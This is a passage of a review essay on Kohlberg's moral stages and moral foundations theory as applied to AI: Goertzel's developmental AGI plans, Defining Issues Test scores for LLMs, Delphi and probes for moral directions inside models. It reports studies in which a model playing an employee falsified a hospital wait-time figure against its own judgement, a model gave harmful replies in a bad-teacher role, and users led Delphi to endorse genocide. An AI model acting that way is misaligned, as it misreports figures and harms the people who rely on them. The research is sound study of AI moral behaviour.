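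The gap between reasoning and action is more serious for an engineer. People can argue well about honesty and then cheat. Kohlberg's defenders answer that he never expected a perfect match. They can also cite a 1980 review by Augusto Blasi, in which 57 of 75 studies found that moral reasoning and behaviour were related, though the relation was usually moderate. But these were studies of people, whose guilt, reputations and friends help them act on their judgements. A machine might have none of these, so its teachers would have to check what it does as well as what it says.

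If Haidt is right that people mostly find their reasons after reaching a verdict, lessons in reasoning might not change the verdict. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied in 2003 that earlier reasoning shapes later intuitions. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after thinking about animals, for example, may in time feel disgust at meat without further thought. This seems right, though incomplete. Goertzel and Pitt's plan allows for it, unlike the classification by Kohlberg levels, because they want a machine to acquire moral habits by practice as well as principles by argument.

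### Skipping the lower stages

Even a sound theory of children's moral development might not apply to machines, though part of the order of the stages seems unavoidable. No system can weigh Heinz's claim against the druggist's until it can represent that they want different things, and Goertzel and Bugaj are right that without this ability it cannot move beyond egoism.

But that argument only shows that some abilities have to come first. Kohlberg's lowest stages also involve motives, chiefly avoiding punishment and getting something in return, and a machine has those motives only if its designers or its training supply them. There seems to be little reason to make a machine selfish just so it can outgrow selfishness. Selfish toddlers do little damage because they are small, but a machine at the pre-ethical stage might already program much better than most adults and could do more harm.

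Language models make the order look even less necessary. They learn from text by people at every stage, and they can produce arguments from rights or universal principles without first being taught to fear punishment. Mindplex's *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well* argues that ordinary moral judgement needs little step-by-step reasoning, and that a language model does well by comparing a situation with many earlier ones. In Goertzel and Bugaj's terms, judging by similar cases is concrete thinking. If so, a system could give sensible everyday verdicts without formal reasoning, and stages of morality would match stages of thinking less closely than they supposed.

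Goertzel and Pitt would probably answer that such a model has only words, because they think principles that a system has never had to apply remain disconnected from the rest of what it knows. The worry is reasonable, but the text also contains millions of stories about people who shared, cheated or kept a promise, so the model learns from examples as well as principles. An experiment could help settle whether these second-hand examples are enough. Researchers could train one copy of a system on lessons in Kohlberg's order and another on the same lessons in random order, then compare how the two behave when nobody is grading them.

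### A human childhood for a different mind

Parents rely on many tendencies they do not teach. A child already minds being scolded, likes company and responds to a crying face. Goertzel and Pitt accept this, tracing human empathy partly to being held by parents in infancy and to breathing in time with other people. They expect a human-like mind in a robot or a video game to lack much of what makes human morals work.

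Goertzel and Pitt conclude that designers should not copy human motivation closely. A person may drop a goal halfway or pursue two that conflict, and people with too much power over others often abuse it. The human brain is at least known to support fairly decent behaviour, but they argue that nobody can predict how human motives would work in something far more intelligent than a human. They would instead give a machine a few explicit top goals, from which it would derive the rest, and let these goals govern much, though not all, of what it does.

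This is a good argument against copying human motives, but it also weakens the case for copying a human childhood. Kohlberg's stages describe how people with human motives develop among other people. The same lessons may not have the same effects on a machine with different motives. Reproach would work only if someone had programmed the machine to want approval, and the plan would then depend on specifying that goal correctly, just as Byrnes's plan depends on specifying the reward correctly.

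Critics have accused people who want to raise an AI like a child of naive anthropomorphism, meaning that they expect human results because they are picturing a human child. Goertzel has replied that most supporters of this approach are not making that mistake. He thinks an OpenCog system would very probably become loving and ethical if people taught it to be, and he bases this on his understanding of its architecture, which he knows differs from the human one in many ways.

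The reply answers the charge as stated, since someone can expect a machine to respond well to kindness for reasons unrelated to children. But Goertzel describes his expectation as an intuition, and it concerns a system that he and his colleagues had only partly built, so other people had little to check it against. He also has not always argued from the system's architecture. When he and Bugaj warn against denying AGIs their freedom, they predict that a machine would behave like a malicious teenager rebelling against oppressive parents. Teenagers rebel for human reasons, such as wanting standing among their friends, and Goertzel and Bugaj do not identify anything in OpenCog that would have the same effect.

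## Moral stages as a test for language models

Goertzel and Bugaj never had a machine that could take their moral lessons. By 2023, language models could discuss the Heinz dilemma fluently without having been led through Kohlberg's stages one by one, and researchers began using the stages to test them. Some gave the models a questionnaire that psychologists use in place of Kohlberg's interview. Others graded the reasons the models gave in their own words.

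### The Defining Issues Test

The questionnaire is James Rest's Defining Issues Test, which dates from the 1970s. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) explains that it differs from Kohlberg's interview by asking people to rank considerations that someone else has written. Respondents read a dilemma and say what the person in it should do, or choose "can't decide". They then rate twelve statements by how much each matters to the decision, and rank the four most important. Most of the statements represent one of Kohlberg's stages, but respondents do not know which. A few are meaningless, and anyone who rates those highly is probably not reading carefully.

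The main result is the P-score, which measures how much weight the respondent gives to post-conventional statements:

P-score = 10 × (sum of the points for stage 5 and 6 statements in the top four)

The statement ranked first is worth 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. These add up to 10, so the score is a percentage of the available points.

One example is a dilemma that Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues wrote for *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023). Timmy, a software engineer, finds a security bug that nobody else knows about. Fixing it would take at least four hours, but in two hours he has to officiate at his best friend's wedding. Suppose a respondent ranks the statements as follows, with each statement's stage inferred from its wording.

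| Rank | Consideration | Stage | Points | Points towards the P-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protecting the rights of customers and the public | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Upholding the rules of his profession and company | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Following his conscience and acting honestly | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Pleasing his friend | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The P-score is 10 × (4 + 2), or 60. It doesn't depend on what the respondent thinks Timmy should do, so someone could rank the statements this way and still say he should go to the wedding. A respondent who ranked at random would average 33, because four of the twelve statements are post-conventional. In dilemmas with only three such statements, the random average is 25 and the highest possible score is 90.

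The test is quick and needs no trained scorer, but it only shows that someone prefers a principled consideration when they see one. They may be unable to produce or argue for it themselves. Its connection to development is also uncertain. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein gave the test to 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence that the stages come in a particular order.

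### Seven models in 2023

Tanmay and colleagues gave the test to seven language models. They used five of Rest's six dilemmas and four new ones that the models could not have seen in training. They left out Rest's dilemma about a doctor and a fatal dose of painkiller because most of the models would not answer it. Models can favour an option because of its position in a list, so they presented each dilemma in 48 versions, with the statements and possible decisions in different orders.

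PaLM-2 did not answer one of the remaining dilemmas, about whether to report an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life. The table gives average P-scores for the other eight.

| Model | P-score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT (December 2022) | 56.4 |
| Llama2-Chat (70B) | 52.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT (July 2023) | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |
| Random ranking | 31.3 |

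In surveys of people, younger high-school students score around 20, older ones around 30, college students and average adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. With the dilemma about the prisoner included, GPT-4 scored 55.7 and was the only model in the graduate students' range. Without that dilemma, the first ChatGPT was also in that range, so removing one dilemma was enough to move a model's score from one human group's range to another's.

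GPT-3 often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content, and so scored about as well as an older high-school student. Comparing models' scores with people's can therefore be misleading. The better models' performance varied between dilemmas. All of them did poorly on the dilemma about the prisoner and on one about whether to hire a minority applicant in a prejudiced community. GPT-4 did worse than most of the others on a new dilemma about a teacher who can rent a room in a vegetarian neighbourhood only if he hides that he eats meat.

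Tanmay and colleagues warned against taking the numbers at face value. The models are now of historical interest. So is the ChatGPT version tested in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023), which scored about as well as undergraduates on a simplified form of the test.

### Thirteen models in their own words

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues returned to a method closer to Kohlberg's interview. They gave 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley, an overfull lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, a theft of food, and a broken promise. Each model answered in three ways: directly, after reasoning step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

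| Stage | Models' answers | Human estimate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

In total, 86 per cent of the answers were post-conventional. Larger models scored slightly higher, but size accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged 5.17, while DeepSeek R1, which is more than 80 times larger, averaged 5.33. Prompt style made no statistically significant difference. The averages were 5.20 for direct answers, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the philosopher prompt.

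Kasat and colleagues call their explanation "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesise that a model learns the language of mature morality without the development that normally leads to it, because developers training it to be an assistant reward answers that appeal to rights, dignity and the avoidance of harm. They concede that the model's answers alone cannot prove this.

Some of the study's figures conflict. It compared each model with people using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. One chart gives a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models, while another puts every model above 0.60, with an average of 0.71. The percentages in the table above give about 0.36, although individual models can differ more from people than their combined answers do. The share of answers at stage 4 is also unclear. A chart of the individual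 models shows stage 4 answers from only two of them, at about 11 per cent each, which would be less than 2 per cent of all answers rather than 10 per cent. The exact size of the difference between models and people is therefore unreliable, but both sets of figures put the great majority of the models' answers at stages 5 and 6.

### Whether to expect stage 4

Kasat and colleagues reason that if models really developed moral reasoning, their answers would come to resemble those of human adults, with stage 4 the most common. This doesn't clearly follow, because people reach stage 4 through years of dealing with parents, friends and institutions. A language model has no such experience, and could learn arguments from principle as early as arguments from law and order.

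The high scores are therefore consistent with ventriloquism, but also with a system that has learned from text how to reason from principles. Matching the human pattern wouldn't settle the question either, because a model that merely copied the average adult would give mostly stage 4 answers. Comparing small models with large ones doesn't reveal development, because the small ones are not earlier versions of the large ones. Researchers could study development by testing copies of one model saved at successive points in its training.

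The human column is a rough estimate in round numbers. Kasat and colleagues credit it partly to the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages. Figures from other studies vary. *Moral judgement among university students in Ica* found 36 per cent of 157 Peruvian students at stage 4 and 16 per cent at stages 5 and 6. *Out of sight out of mind* reports Kohlberg's estimate that 20 to 25 per cent of adults become post-conventional. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24* draws on a long-term study of fairly well-off males, in which stage 5 was rare even in early adulthood.

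None of these figures is close to 86 per cent, so the contrast with people would probably remain with a better estimate. But people in such studies answered an interviewer or filled in a questionnaire, whereas the models wrote short essays that language models graded. Kasat and colleagues did not give the graders any human answers to the same dilemmas. If the graders had placed ordinary people's essays at stage 5 too, much of the contrast would disappear.

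The graders may have rewarded the models' moral language because developers trained them to favour the same kind. GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3 gave similar average grades, between 5.35 and 5.47, but three graders with similar training could share a bias. Kasat and colleagues recognise this problem and address it partly by testing a model specialised in programming, Qwen3-30B Coder, which had presumably received less moral training. They report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower. The vocabulary finding supports them, but the model's average stage of 5.33 equalled DeepSeek R1's and exceeded GPT-4o's. A stronger control would be a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. If the base model argued at stage 4 and the assistant built from it argued at stage 5, that would be good evidence that the assistant training made the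 difference.

### What equal stages hide

Kasat and colleagues also found that a model's stage barely changed from one dilemma to another. The average stage ranged from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley dilemma. They conclude that the models are not responding to the particular problem, because a system that gives identical outputs to different inputs is not reasoning about those inputs.

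But the outputs were not identical. An answer that puts a woman's life before a druggist's property and an answer that a patient has a right to the truth can both be at stage 5, though they appeal to different rights and recommend different acts. The models' decisions in the study also varied with the dilemma. They nearly always favoured breaking the rule in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas, nearly always favoured following it in the doctor's dilemma, and were divided over Heinz and the lifeboat. A six-stage scale is too coarse to capture these differences when the models' answers fall mainly into two stages. Kohlberg also expected people to reason at roughly the same stage across dilemmas, though not as consistently as the models did.

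Scores have varied much more in other tests. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to act as teachers and gave them 88 new dilemmas from school life, such as conflicts between a student's confidence and the school's rules. Nine people with doctoral training in education or ethics graded the answers as pre-conventional (1), conventional (2) or post-conventional (3). The graders agreed well, with an agreement score of 0.80 after correcting for chance.

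Five of the models averaged between 1.97 and 2.00 in English, so almost every answer was conventional, but they averaged between 2.84 and 2.93 in Chinese. One of them was DeepSeek R1, which Kasat and colleagues had placed firmly among the post-conventional models. Its stage evidently depends on the dilemma, the role, the language or the grader, so stage is a poor measure of how far a model has developed.

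The teacher study also has some odd results. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both scored 1.99 in English, but the 32-billion version scored 2.74. Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched off has the same scores in both languages for all five categories, which may be a copying error. Still, human graders working with unfamiliar dilemmas did not find the near-uniform stage 5 and 6 answers that the language-model graders found.

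Jiang and colleagues also tested how the models behaved when a user asked them to play a bad teacher, such as a lazy or insulting one. Switching on Qwen3-235B's reasoning raised its stage score in English from 2.68 to 2.81 but also raised the share of harmful replies from 68 to 89 per cent. The model played the role better with reasoning on, so a high stage score does not guarantee good conduct.

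### Reasons that do not match the choice

Kasat and colleagues found that some models argued at stage 5 or 6 but recommended an action the study classed as stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in the largest models trained for reasoning. Across all the models, though, reasons and actions were fairly strongly associated.

A mismatch of this kind could be the best evidence for ventriloquism, because it would suggest that the moral language has little to do with the decision. However, Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, not to actions. One of the study's charts treats breaking the rule as the principled choice, but this is not always correct, because someone reasoning at stage 5 can keep a promise on the grounds that other people have a right to rely on it.

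A fairer measure would compare the model's choice with its own argument. If an answer puts life before property but concludes that Heinz should not steal the drug, it is incoherent at any moral stage unless it gives a further reason, such as the risk to other patients.

However, incoherence would not show that the model lacks something all people have. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that the values both groups endorsed were only weakly related to those they expressed in particular decisions.

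### Placing oneself on the scale

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five other models to estimate what percentage of their difficult moral decisions they made at each of Kohlberg's stages. The models placed most of their own reasoning at stages 5 and 6, and spread human reasoning more widely over all six.

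Neuman and colleagues treat this as self-description, not a measurement of development. The models have learned what the stages are and which ones the theory ranks highest, and their training favors answers that make them appear thoughtful and impartial. A person's claim to reason mainly from universal principles would not establish their stage of development either. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the essays in Kasat and colleagues' study, because a model asked for its moral reasons may also be giving the kind of answer it has learned to treat as good.

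The eight models also recognised the famous dilemmas and could reproduce the usual arguments about them. When pressed to decide, all eight answered that Heinz was justified in stealing the drug. Neuman and colleagues attribute this partly to the wording, in which the drug is sure to work, the price is outrageous and Heinz has tried everything else. The models' training data probably also included many discussions of the case, so they may have repeated a familiar answer without working one out.

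It is hard to tell how much memorization affects the stage scores. In Kasat and colleagues' results, the two best-known dilemmas, Heinz and the trolley, had the highest averages, but only by a few tenths of a stage. In Tanmay and colleagues' study, the two dilemmas that every model failed came from Rest's published test, not from the new set. But Rest's materials are not freely available, so the models might have been trained on the stories without the statements they had to rank.

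### What a better test would measure

New dilemmas would make memorised answers less useful, but a model could still answer in a well-practised style. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives appropriate answers, and is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that matter morally. To test for competence, an experimenter changes one detail at a time. The verdict on a lie to one's wife should depend on whether the lie is meant to protect a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

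The Heinz dilemma is easy to adapt in this way. Neuman and colleagues suggest making the drug less likely to work, giving the druggist a better motive, leaving Heinz a legal way to get the drug, or having the theft deprive other patients. Heinz could also steal for a stranger. A model that only recalls the usual essay might defend the theft in every version. A model that responds to the reasons should be less likely to defend it when another patient would die, and its answer should not change with irrelevant details such as the appearance of the druggist's shop.

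The experimenter also has to decide who grades the answers. If nobody has shown that language models can recognise what matters morally, using one as the judge assumes what the test is meant to establish. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) partly avoids this by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features before and after an irrelevant change. This measures consistency without requiring a judge of right and wrong, but a model could be consistently wrong.

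Averaging a language model's answers can make its moral preferences look more stable than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, repeatedly asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated a different moral value. If a model rates cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disrespect for authority, a consistent ranking requires it to rate cruelty as worse than disrespect. The models' choices fitted some consistent ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions, but only 8 sets met a stricter test that required clear preferences. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have a stable ranking, but none of those rankings matched any of the separate sets those models had answered.

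An average moral stage could mislead in the same way, so researchers should report how often a model's stage changes when they reorder or reword a question. Wasson and colleagues tested the models without extended reasoning, and the models' choices might have been steadier with it.

The most direct way to test whether a model's moral language guides its conduct is to ask it for a judgement and then put it in the situation. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with 248 scenarios. In one, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. A bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, depends on the reported wait being below 30 minutes. The model first reads about Dana and judges which option is right. In a separate conversation, it plays Dana and has to choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, judged that she should enter the true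 figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

Every scenario also has a version without the pressure, in which, for example, nobody's job is at stake. OLMo-3 acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the screening, and did so less often without the pressure. The model could explain its judgement at length but had to act by replying with a single letter. This difference in format can't fully explain the contradictions, because they would then be just as common without the pressure.

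Training after the text-prediction phase made a large difference. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the same gap between judgement and action, but Tulu 3, which another developer built from the same base model, had no detectable gap. This partly supports Kasat and colleagues' view that assistant training can leave a model's moral talk poorly connected to its moral choices, but it also shows that this outcome is avoidable.

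When the two models with a gap between their judgements and choices were allowed to reason about the stakes before acting, the gap narrowed. But Reblitz-Richardson then wrote scenarios in which obeying a written rule would harm someone who was not present. In these scenarios, reasoning made both OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to follow the rule, although GPT-OSS-20B had shown no gap in the main test. A test of post-conventional reasoning should include cases like these, because much of the difference between stage 4 and stage 5 is the ability to tell when a rule has stopped protecting people.

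## Moral foundations in datasets and inside language models

Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give for their moral judgements. If Haidt is right that people usually reach those judgements by intuition first, an account of the intuitions may be more useful. He and his colleagues proposed one, called moral foundations theory. Of the modern theories borrowed by AI researchers, it is the closest to a theory of moral instinct. AI researchers have used it to label everyday rules of conduct and, more recently, to look for moral concepts inside language models.

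### A first draft that culture revises

Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004, and Jesse Graham, Haidt and colleagues set it out most fully in 2013. They think human ancestors repeatedly faced a few social problems, and that evolution prepared the mind to notice each one and react with feeling. Culture then extends the reaction to new things.

| Foundation | Problem behind it | Something that triggers it today |
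|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | A picture of a baby seal |
| Fairness | Gaining from cooperation without being cheated | A vending machine that keeps your money |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | A sports team |
| Authority | Getting on with people of higher and lower rank | A boss |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Avoiding disease and contamination | An idea that one's group considers taboo |

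Haidt later added a sixth foundation, liberty. Each foundation works much like one of McDougall's instincts.

Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean organised in advance of experience, a definition they took from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Genes supply a first draft of the moral mind, and growing up in a particular culture revises it. A child who bows to elders every day will probably develop stronger intuitions about authority than a child who calls adults by their first names, though both began with the same draft. Graham and colleagues also divide the foundations into those that protect individuals (care and fairness) and those that bind people into groups (loyalty, authority and purity). In American surveys, liberals mainly value the first two, while conservatives value all five.

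The idea of a revisable draft makes the innateness claim hard to test, because supporters can attribute near-universal condemnation of cruelty to the draft and any society's tolerance of it to revision. Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that the theory was too vague about what is innate. Some psychologists, including Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, argue that the separate foundations are unnecessary because all moral judgements are based on perceived harm.

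### One rule and its labels

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues turned moral foundations theory into labels on a large scale in *Social Chemistry 101* (2020). They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby, and the collection of short stories that Rashkin and colleagues had used. Crowd workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb that the situations brought to mind, phrased as if for a five-year-old. The dataset, Social-Chem-101, covers the norms of English-speaking North America. Researchers have since reworded some of its items to add emotion.

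The workers' rules for the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me" include that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge. For each rule, a worker picked out the act being judged, then labelled the rule and the act. The table shows how someone might fill in the form for the rule about betrayal.

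| What the worker decides | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which act the rule judges | Betraying a friend |
| Who should follow the rule | The friend |
| Whom the act concerns most | The friend |
| Whether that person does it here | Yes, by stealing |
| How many people would agree with the rule | Most |
| How many would judge the act this way | Most |
| Moral foundation | Loyalty |
| How good or bad the act is | Bad |
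| Whether it is legal | Legal |
| Cultural pressure | Against it |
| Kind of rule | Morality, as opposed to manners, advice or a plain fact |
| Whether people do the act or undergo it | They do it |

The rule against stealing would get different labels for the same event, probably "fairness" and "illegal". The foundation assigned to an event therefore depends on how one looks at it. The Heinz case could likewise be labelled as care for his wife, fairness to the druggist or the authority of the law.

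Forbes and colleagues trained several language models of the time to write rules for new situations. People rated T5's rules the most relevant, at 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3, while rules picked at random scored about 1.25. The models had less success writing rules to fit a given foundation label. The best score was 0.81 out of 1, and a rule picked at random scored 0.75. Most foundations probably don't apply to most rules, which would make a high score easy to get.

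In another experiment, a model wrote rules for 50,000 political headlines. It wrote more rules about fairness and care for headlines from left-leaning outlets, and more about loyalty and purity for those from right-leaning outlets, which is consistent with Graham's surveys. Forbes and colleagues describe this as strong support for the surveys, but the largest correlation was only 0.05, so an outlet's politics accounted for at most about 0.25% of the variation.

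### Delphi

In October 2021, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a model that judged any act a user described. They started with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that had extra training on commonsense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements from five datasets. One of these was Social-Chem-101, from which they used the acts and verdicts but not the moral foundation labels. Delphi could produce a free-text judgement of an act, a yes-or-no answer to a moral claim, or a comparison of two acts. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

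Crowd workers accepted 92.1 per cent of Delphi's judgements in the original evaluation, compared with 52.3 per cent for GPT-3 without examples. These figures are now dated, but at the time they showed that training on crowd judgements could add a great deal to what a language model had learned by predicting text. However, the test items resembled the training data, and users of the public website soon found wordings that led Delphi to make bad judgements, such as approving of genocide as long as it made everybody happy.

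Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that a collection of crowd workers' opinions is not an ethical theory, and that averaging those opinions favours the majority view within one group. They also argued that Delphi could not stay descriptive, because a machine that answers "it's wrong" is telling its user what to think. In their view, Delphi gave verdicts without being able to take responsibility for them.

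Jiang and her colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that modelled people's judgements, and that nobody should take moral advice from it. They wanted other AI systems to use such models to avoid harmful or offensive behaviour. They argued that these systems already make choices that affect people, so building them without any representation of social norms would not be neutral. They acknowledged Delphi's American slant and its biases, and suggested combining crowd judgements with top-down principles.

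The reply is reasonable for a model that works behind the scenes, for example by flagging cruel sentences for a story-writing program. It is much less convincing for a public website that gave verdicts on request. Talat and colleagues were also right that it matters whose judgements are sampled, whether or not what is right can be derived from what people believe. A model trained on North American judgements describes the views of North Americans, and a user in Lagos or Seoul cannot tell from its one-line answers whose opinion they are reading.

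### Directions for the five foundations

Newer language models can judge everyday acts without a dataset like Delphi's. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models have separate internal representations of the five foundations, and whether these come from learning to predict text or from later training as an assistant. They compared seven base models with the assistants built from them. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

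They started with short scenarios that psychologists had written for each foundation. For care, one is about a teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway. With a language model's help they expanded each set to about 200 scenarios, and added a similar set about breaches of mere convention. They then ran every scenario through a model and recorded its activity at the last word. The direction for a foundation is a difference between two averages:

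direction for care = average activity on care scenarios − average activity on convention scenarios

Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) on the care scenarios and (1, 1) on the others. The difference is (2, 0), so the care direction lies along the first number. A new text with activity (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 for care, because the second number doesn't affect the score. Activity in real models consists of thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

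To test the directions, Yu and colleagues scored Reddit comments that people had already labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, comments labelled with a foundation tended to score higher on its direction than comments from a non-moral baseline, but the separation was weak. In the median base model, a randomly chosen authority comment scored higher on the authority direction than a randomly chosen baseline comment about 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for loyalty was 56%. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 66% across the five foundations.

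These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from whichever layer of each model separated the comments best. The directions came from tidy one-sentence scenarios, though, so some loss was inevitable on messier Reddit comments. Each direction carries some information about its foundation, but Yu and colleagues' description of the foundations as "highly separable" seems too strong.

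The base models already had the directions, but later training changed them differently in each family. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 standard deviations and for purity in Mistral by 0.25, but weakened the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Some weakening is unsurprising, because Yu and colleagues compared each pair of models at the layer that was best for the base model. Llama's directions also became more consistent. In the 8-billion-parameter base model, a third of the layers had a direction backwards, so labelled comments scored lower than the baseline. Training as an assistant cut this share to 4 per cent.

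Yu and colleagues then steered the models by adding a foundation's direction, which raised a model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire almost linearly in 68 of 70 cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they again chose the best layer for each case, and a small push in almost any direction changes a network's output almost linearly. A better test is whether steering also affects answers to other questionnaires. Steering the models from authority towards care moved their answers about general values the way psychologists would predict in 76 per cent of cases, where chance would give about half. It moved their stated politics the predicted way in only 4 of 14 models.

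### Are there really five?

The directions do not match Graham's two groups. In all 14 models, the directions for loyalty and authority were so close that they were barely distinct. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care. Purity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar pattern in three other base models, using six foundations and a different method. Each moral sentence was paired with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For each foundation, a simple classifier learned to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, and its weights gave the foundation's direction. On a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are at right angles, the foundations averaged about 0.26, while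 six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but it may be emotional charge, since moral sentences are often upsetting.

The theory's two groups did not appear here either. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, and the theory's split never ranked above fourth, though a test with so few possibilities provides only weak evidence. In the layer that Reblitz-Richardson examined most closely, loyalty and authority were again the closest pair, and fairness was again closer to authority than to care. Purity was less isolated than in the other study and often paired with care.

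Yu and colleagues conclude that their results favour several foundations over a single concern with harm. The results do suggest more than one dimension, but they are poor evidence for exactly five if loyalty and authority nearly coincide. The evidence about people is also mixed, since surveys outside the West often do not find the two groups of foundations. A model that lacks these groups may therefore still resemble many of the people whose text it learned from.

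### Meaning or vocabulary

A scenario about authority is likely to mention a teacher or a boss, and one about purity may mention blood or dirt, so a direction could pick up such words without representing anything moral. Yu and colleagues checked that their sets of scenarios had similar lengths and that differences in positive or negative tone did not follow a single pattern, but neither check rules out the possibility that the directions reflect vocabulary.

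Some of their own findings make it a serious possibility. They broke the models' activity down into simpler features and looked at the web pages that activated each one most. In Llama-3.1-8B, some features that they matched to care responded to descriptions of atrocities, as one would hope. But the examples for another care feature include the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*, a feature matched to authority responded to the job title "assistant professor", and one matched to purity responded to a page about how the body breaks down drugs.

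Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest the same thing. The classifiers could detect every foundation in the first layer, before the model has done much to combine words into meanings. They also used the average activity over a whole sentence, so one telling word could be enough to reveal the foundation. The neutral twins controlled for topic, but a moral sentence and its twin must still differ in some words.

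Vocabulary alone could therefore explain how models detect the foundations. It is a less obvious explanation for the effects of steering, though steering a model towards words about suffering might also change its answers to a questionnaire about suffering. A better test would use sentences that contain the same words in different roles, which a program that only counts words cannot tell apart. For example, "The boy obeyed his teacher and mocked the girl" is mainly about care, while "The boy mocked his teacher and obeyed the girl" is mainly about authority.

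Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as one in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The two foundations involved explained about 12 per cent of the direction for a dilemma, compared with about 4 per cent for pairs of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson thinks the rest represents the conflict itself. Some of it could equally be noise, because each dilemma direction came from only 16 pairs of sentences.

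### Railton's alternative to a moral faculty

Before training, a language model contains nothing about morality. Reblitz-Richardson followed one model from the start of training and found that the classifiers were 51 per cent accurate at first, no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose to 73 per cent after 1,000 training steps and 97 per cent after 5,000. The model learned whatever the classifiers detect through the same training that taught it spelling and grammar.

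This seems to favour the philosopher Peter Railton's view over that of the nativists. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argued that people can acquire moral intuitions through general learning, without an innate moral faculty. He points out that even with an innate rule against harm, an infant would still have to learn to recognise harm and to tell an intention from an accident, and that learning would already account for much of what the rule was supposed to explain.

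He thinks the rest of the work follows from the need to predict other people. A rat exploring a maze builds a map that does not depend on where the rat is standing, and can use it to find short cuts it has never taken. Similarly, to predict what adults will do, a child has to represent what is good or bad for them, not just for itself. At eight months, infants prefer a puppet that hinders a troublemaker to one that helps it. By three or four, children in many cultures treat hurting someone as worse than breaking a rule of etiquette, although few parents teach them the distinction. Some six-year-olds in meat-eating families give up meat for the animals' sake.

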